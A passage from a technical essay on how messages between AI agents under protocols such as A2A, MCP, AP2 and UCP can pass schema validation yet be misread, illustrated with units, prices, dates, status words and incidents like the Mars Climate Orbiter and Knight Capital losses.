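| `FAILED` | It has finished with an error | Start a new task |
| `CANCELED` | It stopped before completion | Start a new task |
| `REJECTED` | It has decided not to do the work | Start a new task |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | Ask again later |

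Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks are final. A client cannot reopen one, and most of the protocol's named errors enforce this or similar limits:

| Forbidden move | Named error |
| --- | --- |
| Sending a message to a task that has ended | `UnsupportedOperationError` |
| Cancelling a task that has ended | `TaskNotCancelableError` |
| Referring to a task that does not exist or that the client may not see | `TaskNotFoundError` |
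| Requesting a stream of updates from an agent whose card does not offer one | `UnsupportedOperationError` |
| Setting up push notifications that the card does not offer | `PushNotificationNotSupportedError` |
| Sending a media type that the agent does not support | `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` |
| Returning a response that breaks the rules for the operation | `InvalidAgentResponseError` |

Only the error in the last row concerns the agent's own behavior. Ghumare reports that the server in the official Python kit raises it if an agent streams a plain message after a task, sends two plain messages, or sends a status update before the task. None of these checks depends on what the task is about.

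If the assistant discovers that the flight goes to the wrong Springfield, it cannot undo the booking with `CancelTask`, because the task has already ended. It has to start a new task asking the agent to cancel the ticket. The new message can cite the old task, and the agent SHOULD take the old task into account.

### When the remote agent asks

An A2A agent asks for clarification mainly by moving the task into the `INPUT_REQUIRED` state. The client replies with the same task identifier, and the work resumes. In the specification's example, a client writes "Book me a flight" and the agent asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York", and the example ends there. The client hasn't given a date or chosen among New York's airports, and no rule requires the agent to ask about either.

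The specification states that agents "can" request input this way but not when they should, so an agent that books the first Springfield it finds has broken no rule. An agent can also set the state without attaching a message that asks the question. The rules for `AUTH_REQUIRED` are stricter, because the agent normally MUST explain what authorization it needs. A cautious developer could use that state to get the traveller's approval before payment.

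An MCP server can attach a schema to its question, but A2A's core has no equivalent, so the question and the answer are normally free text. As in MCP, the client's model may answer without consulting the traveller.

An agent can also ask its question in a plain message before it creates a task, but the client may not recognise it as one. Ghumare advises developers to treat a plain message as a complete answer with no associated task, yet the specification also allows plain messages for clarification. "Which Springfield?" and "Your flight is booked" would both be plain messages, so a client needs to interpret the text to know whether the exchange is over.

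### What "completed" means

In the Springfield case the agent does not ask. It books a seat to Illinois and returns an artifact, which is A2A's term for the output of a task:

```json
{"task": {
   "id": "task-31",
   "contextId": "ctx-8",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
   "artifacts": [{
     "artifactId": "art-1",
     "name": "Booking",
     "parts": [{"data": {"destination": "Springfield", "price": 180},
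                "mediaType": "application/json"}]}]}}
```

The protocol defines `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` as the state of a task that "has finished successfully", but the remote agent alone decides when to set it. The protocol has no step for the client to accept or dispute the result, or for a third party to confirm it. The agent may also report success in good faith and be wrong. For example, it may book a flight to the wrong Springfield and mark the task completed because the booking matched its understanding of the request.

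Completion does not guarantee a result. Agents SHOULD return results as artifacts, but the artifacts field is optional, and one of the specification's examples is a completed task with no artifact. A client can easily check for a missing artifact, but to detect the wrong Springfield, it would need a more precise destination in the artifact and a reason to compare that destination with the traveller's plans.

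Some companies add their own acceptance test. Macaroon Network, a marketplace for services that agents can buy, promises in its card that each listing has a testable condition and that payment settles only when the condition is met. For a flight, the condition might be that the airport code in the booking matches the one in the order, though the two sides would have to agree on the code first.

### Opaque execution

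One of A2A's guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without revealing their plans, memory or tools. A copy of the project's introduction on the code-hosting site GitLink gives security and the protection of intellectual property as the reasons. A travel company, for example, may want to hide its prompts and suppliers from competitors. Opacity also lets it replace its model without requiring changes from its clients.

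This leaves the client with little to check the result against. It cannot find out through the core protocol whether the travel agent considered Massachusetts, looked up current fares or passed the work to another company. Like a person who hires a human travel agent, the client can ask how the agent understood the request, but the answer will be another unverified report.

Agent2Agent doesn't guarantee a complete record of the exchange either. If the client's connection drops as the agent sends the status message "Assuming Springfield, Illinois" during the task, the client may never receive it. The message may also be missing from the task's history, because the agent decides which messages to keep there. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. To make sure the client receives the assumption, the travel company's developer would have to put it in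 the artifact, but no rule requires this.

A client can't retrieve a log of past states either. Version 0.3 had a flag for agents that kept such a history, but *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that the project removed the flag because no operation existed to read the history.

### How many published cards conform

All of these guarantees depend on a card that a client can read. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes how APIs.io, a catalogue of companies' programming interfaces, searched for such cards in July 2026. Its software requested a card from each of 22,341 web hosts drawn from the catalogue's listings, trying both the current path and the one used before version 0.3, and checked the structure of any response. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, only 65 served a card. Ten of those cards passed every check, 14 had minor faults and 41 had serious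 ones, such as giving `capabilities` as a list instead of an object.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports that by September the catalogue had found cards from 421 providers. It graded 258 of them (61%) as conformant, and 124 failed a serious check. Thirty-six cards, some of which may also be included in these counts, were at the old path, where a current client would not look. The share of conformant cards had quadrupled since July, but the totals do not show how much of the increase came from companies repairing their cards and how much came from new cards that were better from the start.

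APIs.io says that it tests against version 1.0, yet it marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, instead of `additionalInterfaces`, which version 1.0 abolished. Version 1.0 also removed the version number from the top level of the card, so some of the cards that APIs.io faulted for having no version may have been correct. Some of the other faults, such as the list in place of an object, are errors in either version. APIs.io also passed cards written for an earlier version. Of the first 14 agents on its conformant list, ten declare version 0.3, and a client that supports only 1.0 could not use a card in that format. The true number of valid 1.0 cards could therefore be higher or lower than 258.

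Lane blames the lack of feedback, since a company that publishes a faulty card gets no notice of the error. The project offers an inspector that validates cards, but using it is optional.

A card can also pass the structural checks without leading to an A2A agent. Lane found that two of the ten conformant cards in July, those of the software company Pydantic and the concert archive Phish.in, pointed to MCP servers. Lumar's checker accepts the 0.3 and 1.0 card formats and also contacts the addresses in the card. Even a well-formed card fails if none of its addresses exists. If an address requires a login or returns an unclear response, Lumar leaves that part of the result undecided.

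## Why a valid message can still be misread

A validator is a function V that takes a document d and returns pass or fail. The sender interprets the document as I_s(d), and the receiver interprets it as I_r(d). A semantic mismatch occurs when V(d) = pass but I_s(d) ≠ I_r(d).

Suppose a weather service sends a document d containing the number 22.5, meaning a temperature in Celsius. One receiver reads it as Celsius and another as Fahrenheit. V(d) is the same for both because, under the draft standard by Dusseault and colleagues, the result depends only on the schema and the document. But only the Celsius reader agrees with the sender, so a pass cannot establish that I_s(d) = I_r(d), however strict the schema is. The same holds if the sender changes and the receiver stays the same.

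To rule out the mismatch, someone has to supply what V lacks. The sender can add information to the message, such as the unit. The two parties can agree beforehand that all temperatures are in Celsius. Or someone can check the message against the world, for example by reading a thermometer.

### A temperature whose unit is only a description

Model Context Protocol's page on tools includes a weather tool whose output schema defines the temperature like this:

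```json
"temperature": {"type": "number",
                "description": "Temperature in celsius"}
```

The sample response gives a temperature of 22.5. Another weather tool on the same page returns the text "72°F", which is nearly the same temperature, since 22.5 °C is 72.5 °F. If a developer connected the first tool to a data source that reports Fahrenheit, the server would send 72.5, and the message would still pass validation.

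It would pass because `type` in JSON Schema is an assertion, a keyword that can make a document fail, while `description` is an annotation, which attaches information to a document that has already passed. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines both keywords for the 2020-12 version, which MCP uses by default, and presents descriptions as a way to decorate a user interface. The core document of the same version, which Dusseault and colleagues are now revising, lets each application use annotations in its own way. In one of its examples, two descriptions apply to the same value, and the schema's author and the application's programmer have to agree on how to combine them.

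A developer can read "Temperature in celsius" in the output schema and write code to match. A language model can read it too, if the client shows it the schema. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a guide to the official Python SDK, the model sees only the text of a result. In the guide's example, that text gives the temperature as 16.2 with no unit.

The unit can also be lost earlier. Another function in the guide has a comment specifying "whole degrees Celsius", but the output schema the kit generates from that function describes only an integer called `result`.

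The guide's weather tool has the same three fields as the one in the specification, with the same types. But `humidity` is a percentage in the specification (sample value 65) and a fraction from 0 to 1 in the guide (sample value 0.83). A developer who swapped one server for the other would get no validation error, and an application that expected percentages would display 83% humidity as less than 1%.

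*Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), the proposal that widened MCP's schema support, uses an hourly forecast with temperatures of 68, 72 and 75 but no unit. A reader can tell they are in Fahrenheit because no weather station has ever measured air at 68 °C. Temperatures of 8, 10 and 12 would have been plausible on either scale.

### Limits that work on warm days

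The developer can build that kind of reasoning into the schema. Air temperatures on Earth stay between about -90 and 60 °C, so the schema could set those numbers as the minimum and maximum, and 72.5 would then fail.

A temperature of C degrees Celsius is 1.8C + 32 in Fahrenheit. That number is 60 or less only if C is at most (60 − 32) / 1.8, or about 15.6. The limits therefore catch the error on warm days and miss it on cold ones:

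| True temperature | Number sent in Fahrenheit | Validation | What a Celsius reader understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 °C | 86 | fail | Nothing, because the message is rejected |
| 22.5 °C | 72.5 | fail | Nothing, because the message is rejected |
| 15 °C | 59 | pass | 59 °C |
| 5 °C | 41 | pass | 41 °C |
| -10 °C | 14 | pass | 14 °C |
| -40 °C | -40 | pass | -40 °C, which happens to be right |

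(Below about -68 °C, the Fahrenheit number drops under -90 and fails validation again, but that hardly matters outside Antarctica.) A developer who launched the tool in Oslo in December might not see an error until spring.

Tighter limits catch more Fahrenheit readings. If the true temperature in °C always lies between a and b, limits of a and b catch all of them as long as 1.8a + 32 is greater than b. With a summer range of 20 to 45 °C, the lowest Fahrenheit reading would be 68, so none would pass. With a winter range of -20 to 10 °C, the lowest would be -4, and many would pass. The developer has to know the local climate and the season to choose such limits, so they are a rough check of the reading against real conditions.

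Limits also apply only to what the sender wrote. If the server correctly sends 22.5 and the receiving application displays it as Fahrenheit, the message contains no error for a validator to find.

### What stronger schemas buy

A better schema would require the sender to state the unit and would set separate limits for each one:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"temperature": {"type": "number"},
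                "unit": {"enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
 "required": ["temperature", "unit"],
 "if": {"properties": {"unit": {"const": "celsius"}}},
 "then": {"properties": {"temperature":
           {"minimum": -90, "maximum": 60}}},
 "else": {"properties": {"temperature":
           {"minimum": -130, "maximum": 140}}}}
```

The sender can no longer omit the unit or invent a spelling for it. If it sends 72.5 with "fahrenheit", the message passes and the receiver can convert the number. (Health data standards go further and take their units from a published code list.) Each keyword catches a particular kind of error:

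| Keyword | What it catches | What still passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `enum` | A unit that is not on the list, such as "kelvin" | The wrong unit from the list |
| `const` | Any unit except the one allowed | A Fahrenheit number labelled "celsius" |
| `required` | A missing unit | A unit that the software fills in by default |
| `dependentRequired` | A temperature without a unit, in a schema where both are optional | The same default unit |
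| `if` and `then` | A number that is implausible for its stated unit | 41 labelled "celsius" on a day when it is 5 °C |
| `format`, if switched on | A date written as "next Tuesday" | A correctly written date on which the traveller does not want to fly |

Some keywords test only one type of value. `maximum`, for example, applies to numbers and ignores everything else, so a schema that sets a maximum of 60 but omits `type` accepts the string "72.5".

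`format` is the least dependable keyword in the table because its effect depends on the software. Validators used to enforce it as an assertion, but inconsistently. JSON Schema's *2019-09 Release Notes* (2019) announced that `format` would no longer be an assertion by default, and said the change was acceptable partly because the inconsistency frustrated schema authors. The 2020-12 version, like the later draft, keeps the check off by default. If a user switches it on, the validator SHOULD make a best effort to check values but MAY accept everything.

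A schema author who wants `format` enforced can define a custom set of keywords that makes it an assertion. A validator that cannot check all the standard formats MUST then refuse to process the schema. Even this check covers only how a value is written. Wright and colleagues do not expect a validator to send an email to find out whether an address exists, and they recommend that applications do their own semantic checks.

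Validation software still differs in whether it checks formats. The Python library jsonschema has never checked them by default, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas version 1 of the official MCP kit for TypeScript did check them. In the version 2 documentation, Model Context Protocol's *validators/ajv* warns that developers who rebuild the old validator will silently lose the check if they leave out one function call. One server could therefore accept "next Tuesday" while another with the same schema rejects it. JSON Schema's technical committee has voted to make `format` an assertion by default again, but as of July, JSON Schema (2026) had not yet published its changes since version 2020-12.

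### Could a good enough schema solve the problem?

Where these failures come from ambiguity, poor schemas are largely to blame, and good ones would prevent them. For example, a required unit field ensures that a temperature comes with a word like "celsius", which two competent developers will understand in the same way.

But a unit field removes the ambiguity only if the sender fills it in correctly and the receiver reads it. A developer may hard-code "celsius" and later switch to a sensor that reports Fahrenheit. An application written before the field existed may ignore it and treat every number as Celsius. In the notation above, the new field turns d into a longer document d′, but V(d′) still depends only on d′.

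A strict schema can encourage a false label. Suppose a thermostat tool accepts only "celsius", and a model's call with 72 and "fahrenheit" fails. The model can correct the call by converting 72 to 22.2 and changing the label, or it can change only the label. Without limits on the number, both versions pass. If the schema also limits the temperature to between 5 and 30, the relabelled 72 fails. The lowest allowed setting, 5 °C, is 41 °F, so these limits would catch every allowed setting sent in Fahrenheit by mistake. Schemas with such limits can nearly eliminate unit errors where plausible values on one scale are implausible on the other. They do much less for outdoor temperatures, or for quantities that vary widely.

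### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how the agency lost a spacecraft to a unit error even though the two teams involved had a written agreement on units. Lockheed Martin built the orbiter and operated it in flight, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its path. After the launch in December 1998, the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to remove momentum built up in its reaction wheels, the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also changed its course slightly, so software on the ground recorded the effect in a file for the navigators.

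An interface specification defined the format of this file and required values in newton-seconds, but the software that wrote the file used pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so for a push of 44.5 newton-seconds the file contained 10, which the navigation software read as 10 newton-seconds. It therefore underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45. The specification defined what I_s and I_r were supposed to be, but one of the two programs did not follow it.

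Range limits might not have helped, because they could have caught every wrong value only if the largest plausible push was less than 4.45 times the smallest.

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails from Lockheed Martin about the timing of the firings and modelled the effects themselves. By April 1999 the format had been corrected, so the navigators began to use the files, which still had the wrong units.

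Within a week, something was clearly wrong with the data. But the navigators' Doppler measurements could directly detect only motion along the line between the orbiter and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, so the small errors accumulated.

The navigators' last course correction aimed for a first closest approach to Mars of 226 km. The orbiter could not be expected to survive below 80 km. On 23 September 1999 it passed behind Mars and did not make contact again. Engineers discovered the unit error six days later, and a new calculation with corrected values put the closest approach at 57 km.

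The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end, and it concluded that the developers had not properly used the interface specification in their own tests. During the flight, the orbiter also calculated its own velocity changes, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

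The board also listed understaffing, poor training and weak communication among eight contributing causes, so an end-to-end test alone might not have saved the mission. Still, failing to notice the error mattered as much as making it. Edward Stone, JPL's director, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in the laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. For the next spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, the board recommended auditing all data passed between the two teams for compliance with the interface specification.

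An end-to-end test sends a case with a known answer through both programs and checks what comes out. To test the weather tool, a developer could put its sensor in ice water and see whether the traveller's application shows 0 °C. This would reveal an error by the sender or receiver, unless two errors cancelled out. The developer has to choose the case well, because a test at -40 degrees would pass even if one program used Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

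JPL and Lockheed Martin could have run a test like this before launch, because each knew which program would read or write the file. An agent that finds a weather server on its own has had no chance to test it beforehand. It could compare the server's first few readings with those of another service, but it would need to know which unit that service uses.

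## Kinds of mismatch that pass validation

A temperature in the wrong unit is a simple case, because the whole error comes from one missing word. Messages between agents also contain prices, dates, names, blank fields and words such as "completed", and two competent developers can interpret any of these differently.

### Money

A traveller's assistant might send a booking agent this spending limit:

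```json
{"max": 10000, "currency": "USD"}
```

A spending limit of 10000 means $10,000 if the receiver counts in dollars and $100 if it counts in cents. If the traveller meant $100, a receiver that counts in dollars could spend up to a hundred times the intended limit.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends A2A so that an agent can prove that a user authorised a purchase. Many payment systems avoid decimals by counting in minor units, such as cents. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a payment amount this way, so 27999 means $279.99. But AP2's full documentation also gives an example of a permitted price range from 10.00 to 100.50, which looks like dollars. One sample purchase costs 199.0 in the merchant's checkout and 19900 in the payment. An agent that copied 199.0 into the payment would authorise $1.99, and a validator would accept it because JSON Schema treats any number with a zero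 fractional part as an integer.

AP2's budget rule doesn't specify a unit. Its example sets a maximum of 1000.00 USD, but the software that checks the budget has to add up payment amounts in cents. If it compared the two numbers without converting them, a $1,000 budget would run out after $10 of spending.

An easy remedy is to put the scale in the field's name. Google's *Amount*, part of an interface for electronic wallets, uses the field name `amountMicros`, so a developer can see that $279.99 must be written as 279990000. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.0*, a third-party library for AP2, uses a decimal called `value` instead. Confusing that library's format with the current AP2 format would probably cause a validation failure, but only because the field names differ.

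Tax causes a subtler problem. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a set of rules for shopping through agents, and Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* explains how shops should use it. In markets where prices include tax, the subtotal must include it too, and shops should leave out the separate tax line. So this line can mean 120 to pay, or 120 plus tax:

```json
{"type": "subtotal", "amount": 12000}
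```

An agent that compares a hotel in London with one in New York could pick the more expensive one if only one of the prices includes tax. The total tax field in Shopify's checkout software is similarly ambiguous, because it contains either the tax a buyer can expect to pay or the tax already included in the prices (Shopify, 2025). If an agent adds a tax of 20 to a price of 120 that already includes it, the traveller sees 140. The agent can detect this error when the message also gives a total. For example, if the subtotal and the total are both 120, the tax is 20 and there are no discounts, the subtotal must include the tax.

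### Time

A planner agent orders a taxi for a traveller in Boston:

```json
{"pickup": "2026-12-14T08:00:00"}
```

The pickup is meant for eight in the morning in Boston. If the taxi company's server interprets the time as universal time (UTC), the car comes at three in the morning. The schema can prevent this by requiring an offset from UTC, such as `-05:00`. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) requires dates to follow RFC 3339, the internet standard for timestamps, which makes the offset compulsory whenever a date includes a time. A validator that enforces the `date-time` format would reject the taxi order because it has no offset.

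Even without a time of day, an end date is ambiguous because it may or may not count as part of the period. A car rental with a start date of 14 December and an end date of 16 December could last two days or three, and three days cost 50% more. Sending the number of days as well would reveal a mismatch.

AP2 settles the question for payments by including both ends of the permitted period, but the time zone can still surprise the user. In its example, the period ends at 23:59:59 UTC on 30 April, which is just before 5 p.m. in Los Angeles. A traveller who paid there at 6 p.m. on 30 April would be too late.

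### Identity

One identifier can stand for two things. In August 2023 an airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included the waypoint DVL. In a simplified JSON form, that part of the plan would be:

```json
{"waypoint": "DVL"}
```

DVL is the code for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes an airline's flight plan that included Devil's Lake and fully complied with the international rules. A European system added more waypoints, including Deauville, and passed the plan to the UK's air traffic control company. The company's software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and found Deauville among the added waypoints. It then looked for DVL in the airline's original plan and matched it to Devil's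 Lake.

The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the 800 usual in busy periods. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. A plausibility check had caught the misreading, but the software then stopped processing all flight plans instead of setting that one aside.

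The two waypoints are thousands of kilometres apart, so a list of codes with coordinates would have distinguished them. The Civil Aviation Authority panel estimates that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another waypoint.

The reverse error is to have two identifiers for one thing. A cautious traveller might ask for rooms at two hotels in case one cancels:

```json
{"hotels": ["BX-204", "774120"]}
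```

If two booking sites list the same hotel under different numbers, a traveller who books a second hotel as a backup may have reserved the same one twice. Comparing the street addresses would reveal the duplicate.

### Absence

```json
{"hotel": "Harbour Inn", "price": 180, "resort_fee": null}
```

A `null` resort fee may mean that the hotel charges none, that the sending agent does not know the fee, or that resort fees do not apply to this kind of hotel. If the receiving agent treats `null` as zero, it will quote $180, and the traveller may have to pay another $40 at the desk. A developer can separate these cases by adding a field with values such as "none" and "unknown"; otherwise the receiver has to ask which one applies.

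In Shopify's checkout, the shipping cost is undefined until the buyer and the shop have settled it, and the `totalAmount` field is only the minimum the buyer can expect to pay at the current step. Shopify documents both facts clearly, but an agent that sees only the field name and a number could present the minimum as the final price.

A missing field can also mean different things in a request and a response. Under Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, each item can have a field that states how the shop sells it, for instance by weight. If the shop omits the field in a response, it sells the item by the piece. If the shopper's agent omits it in a request, the agent is making no claim about how the item is sold. Copying an item without the field from a response into a new request therefore loses the information that it is sold by the piece. The same document warns agents not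 to treat a missing credential as a sign that a saved payment card is ready to charge, since the basic schema does not distinguish a card that is ready from one that still needs its details.

In AP2, a payment with no execution date is to take place immediately. A developer who hasn't read this rule might think the date hasn't been set yet and wait for it.

### Status words

```json
{"id": "chk_8", "status": "canceled"}
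```

In UCP, a cancelled checkout is a session that has expired or become invalid. An agent that reads "cancelled" in its everyday sense may tell the traveller that the shop has cancelled an order, and the traveller may wait for a refund despite never having been charged.

"Completed" has more than one meaning within the Universal Commerce Protocol. A completed checkout has led to an order, but the goods may not have left the warehouse. The protocol's *Schema Reference* (2026) also allows the status "completed" for an adjustment, such as a refund or a dispute, and describes the field only as the adjustment's status. A completed refund might therefore be one that the shop has sent or one that has reached the customer's bank.

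The word "active" is also ambiguous. A lounge club that reports a traveller's membership as active may mean that the traveller has paid for this year, or only that the account exists.

A missing status can also cause trouble. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, for a rival shopping protocol, lists four statuses: not ready for payment, ready for payment, completed and canceled. Stripe's page on the same protocol adds a fifth, `in_progress`. A client that supports only the first four would detect the fifth as an unrecognized value. But a server limited to those four has to report one of them while it processes a payment, and if it reports "ready for payment", the client may pay again.

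An agent can check what a term means by looking up its definition, but the definition has to be for the right kind of object. For example, the definition of "completed" for a checkout doesn't establish what it means for a refund.

### Effects

Before changing plans, a traveller wants to know what it would cost to cancel a flight. The planner calls a tool named `cancel_booking` with these arguments:

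```json
{"booking_id": "bk_42", "dry_run": true}
```

The planner's model has added `dry_run`, a common name for a preview option, because it has seen other tools with that option, but this tool does not have it. JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the schema forbids them, so the call is valid, and a server that ignores unknown fields will cancel the flight. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema would make the call fail validation.

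Updates are risky for a similar reason. Suppose that a UCP checkout contains a flight, and the agent wants to add a suitcase:

```json
{"id": "chk_8",
 "line_items": [{"item": {"id": "checked_bag"}, "quantity": 1}]}
```

An update in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) replaces the whole checkout. If an agent expects updates to add items, and sends one containing only a bag to a checkout that holds a flight, it will think the basket contains both when it contains only the bag. The agent could find the mistake by counting the items in the response. If it places the order instead, the completed checkout is immutable, and the traveller needs a refund and a new flight.

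### Authority

```json
{"room": "double", "price": 180, "currency": "USD"}
```

A hotel agent that sends this message may be quoting today's price, making an offer it will honour, or recording an order it thinks it has received. If the planner mistakes a quote for an offer and gives up another reservation, the traveller may have no room when the price rises. The planner can ask whether the price is binding and until when.

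The sender's intention can be just as unclear. UCP lets an agent create a checkout without payment details, partly to get a quote, and this request may look the same as the first message of a purchase.

AP2 makes the commitments explicit. The merchant must sign the basket to confirm that it will fulfil it, and the user authorises purchases through two kinds of mandate. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, under which the agent may buy while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Banks and merchants always receive a closed mandate, so they do not have to guess whether a set of conditions is also an order. The conditions may still not match what the user wanted, so AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding to the user before it acts alone.

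### Evidence

```json
{"walk_to_station_minutes": 8}
```

Someone may have timed this walk, a mapping service may have estimated it, or the hotel agent's language model may have produced the number because the brochure describes the hotel as "near the station". A traveller with a train to catch should rely on a timed figure, allow a margin for a mapping estimate and ignore the language model's number, but the same integer passes validation in all three cases.

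The hotel could add a field for the source, but a model that makes up a number can also make up a source. Checking the number against an independent map takes little effort. Some facts, such as how noisy the room is, aren't recorded on any map or register, so the traveller finds them out on arrival.

The Universal Commerce Protocol puts some kinds of evidence in separate fields. For example, a buyer's statement that they are a student goes into a list of claims, and the shop may respond by showing a provisional discount. The shop must not complete the sale until it has verified the claim or the buyer's agent has withdrawn it. Technical data about the buyer's device goes into another field, which must not contain anything the buyer merely asserted.

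A developer can also write a false tool description on purpose, and it passes validation just as an honest mistake would. If the description is deliberately false, asking the server is useless because the answer comes from the same source as the description, so the client needs outside evidence.

### A changed meaning under the same schema

Both sides may agree on a field's meaning and later stop agreeing, without any change to its name or type. Suppose a hotel's agent has always sent the price of the whole stay:

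```json
{"nights": 3, "price": 540}
```

After an update, a hotel's agent sends the price per night, 180, instead of the total for the stay. A planning agent that still treats the number as the total will recommend the hotel as a bargain. Validation cannot detect the change, and neither can an end-to-end test that the two agents' companies ran before the update.

The costliest documented case involved a yes/no flag at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight's order-routing software had once used the flag to switch on a function called Power Peg, which the company stopped using in 2003. In 2012 Knight's developers reused the flag to mark orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. They meant to replace the old code at the same time,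 but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

On 1 August 2012, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth, "yes" still meant Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. In 2005, developers had moved the function that counted how much of an order was already filled out of the Power Peg code, and they had not tested Power Peg again. The server therefore kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

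A new flag would have been safer, because it would not have triggered Power Peg on the old server. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison could have stopped the trading early, though it would not have revealed the cause. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally review such messages.

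Knight controlled all eight servers and could have upgraded them together, but a hotel cannot upgrade other companies' planners. An MCP client may also keep using a stored copy of a tool's old description. AP2 gives each type of mandate a version number, which the receiver must match exactly, and a future incompatible schema would get a new number. A developer could reasonably conclude that a change in meaning does not need a new number if the schema stays the same.

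Google's UCP guide announces one such change, in which `amount` "can now be negative", for example for a discount. An older client that subtracts discounts would turn a price of 100 with a discount of -10 into 110. Developers who read the guide can prepare for this, but to catch unannounced changes, a planner could send the same test request every day and check whether the answer suddenly changes.

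### A hotel booking with three mismatches

A traveller needs a room in Boston for three nights, from Monday 14 December to the morning of Thursday 17 December, and can spend $400 in all. The planner agent wants an offer that it can show the traveller, so it sends the hotel agent this request:

```json
{"city": "Boston", "start_date": "2026-12-14",
 "end_date": "2026-12-16", "max_total": 400, "currency": "USD"}
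```

The hotel agent replies:

```json
{"reference": "H-7731", "start_date": "2026-12-14",
 "end_date": "2026-12-16", "total": 360, "currency": "USD"}
```

Both messages satisfy their schemas, but the agents understand them differently:

| Part of the exchange | What the planner understands | What the hotel agent understands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `end_date` (time) | The last night, so three nights | The day of departure, so two nights |
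| `max_total` and `total` (money) | Tax included | Before a tax of 15% |
| The request itself (authority) | A request for an offer | An order for any room within the limit |

The hotel agent books two nights at a non-refundable rate of $180 a night and charges the traveller's stored card $414, which is $360 plus $54 tax. The planner tells the traveller that it has found three nights for $360.

If the traveller declines, they have paid $414 for a room they did not want. If they accept, they will have to leave on Wednesday. If the room is still free, a third night costs another $207 with tax, for a total of $621.

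If the planner compared the reply with its request, the dates would match, because the hotel agent returned them in the same ambiguous form. A field giving the number of nights would have exposed the first mismatch.

The mismatches also hid one another. If the agents had agreed on the dates, three nights would have cost $540 before tax, and the hotel agent would have found nothing within the limit. If they had agreed that the limit included tax, even two nights would have been too expensive at $414. Correcting only the third mismatch would have given the traveller a chance to refuse, but the offer would still have looked like three nights for $360.

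### Errors over a chain

A request often passes through more than two agents. If each of n handoffs preserves the meaning with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain preserves it with probability p^n. For p = 0.98 and n = 10, that is about 0.82, so nearly one request in five ends up with a different meaning.

| Probability per handoff | 3 handoffs | 10 handoffs | 50 handoffs |
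| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

These probabilities are assumed, not measured. For a chain of ten handoffs to be 99% reliable, each handoff would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

The handoffs are probably not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of requests are clear and always survive a handoff, while 10% are ambiguous and survive each handoff with probability 0.8. The average survival rate per handoff is still 0.98, but the share of requests that survive ten handoffs is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8^10, or about 0.91, compared with 0.82 if the handoffs were independent. Almost nine in ten of the ambiguous requests still go wrong.

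Agents built on the same model, or from the same documentation, may also misread the same messages. This can make a chain more reliable than the formula suggests, because two agents that share an odd reading of "end date" will agree with each other. But it also makes one agent less useful as a check on another. If an agent made errors on 2% of messages and a checker independently missed 2% of those errors, uncaught errors would affect only 0.04% of messages. If both fail on the same messages, the checker catches nothing. When the UK's main flight-planning system disconnected itself, its backup took over and processed the same plan in the same way, and both had shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving it.

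Errors can also cause further errors, as when the wrong number of nights made the hotel's price look acceptable. But a later agent or a person may notice a mistake and fix it, which the formula does not account for. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up.

### Where each kind can be detected

Asking is the most general check, but open-ended questions take more calls than fixed ones. In the flight test by Fleming and colleagues, a model needed about three calls per ambiguous request when it could ask in its own words, but only one when it used the fixed queries of the proposed protocol layer. With those queries, Gemma, the weaker of the two models tested, got 88% of the requests right, compared with 16% when it guessed, although the answers were again scripted. A fixed question such as "How many nights?" may therefore be worth including in every booking.

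Some kinds of mismatch appear twice in the table below because their variants need different checks. Each entry gives the lowest-effort check that is likely to work.

| Where to detect it | Kind of mismatch | What exposes it |
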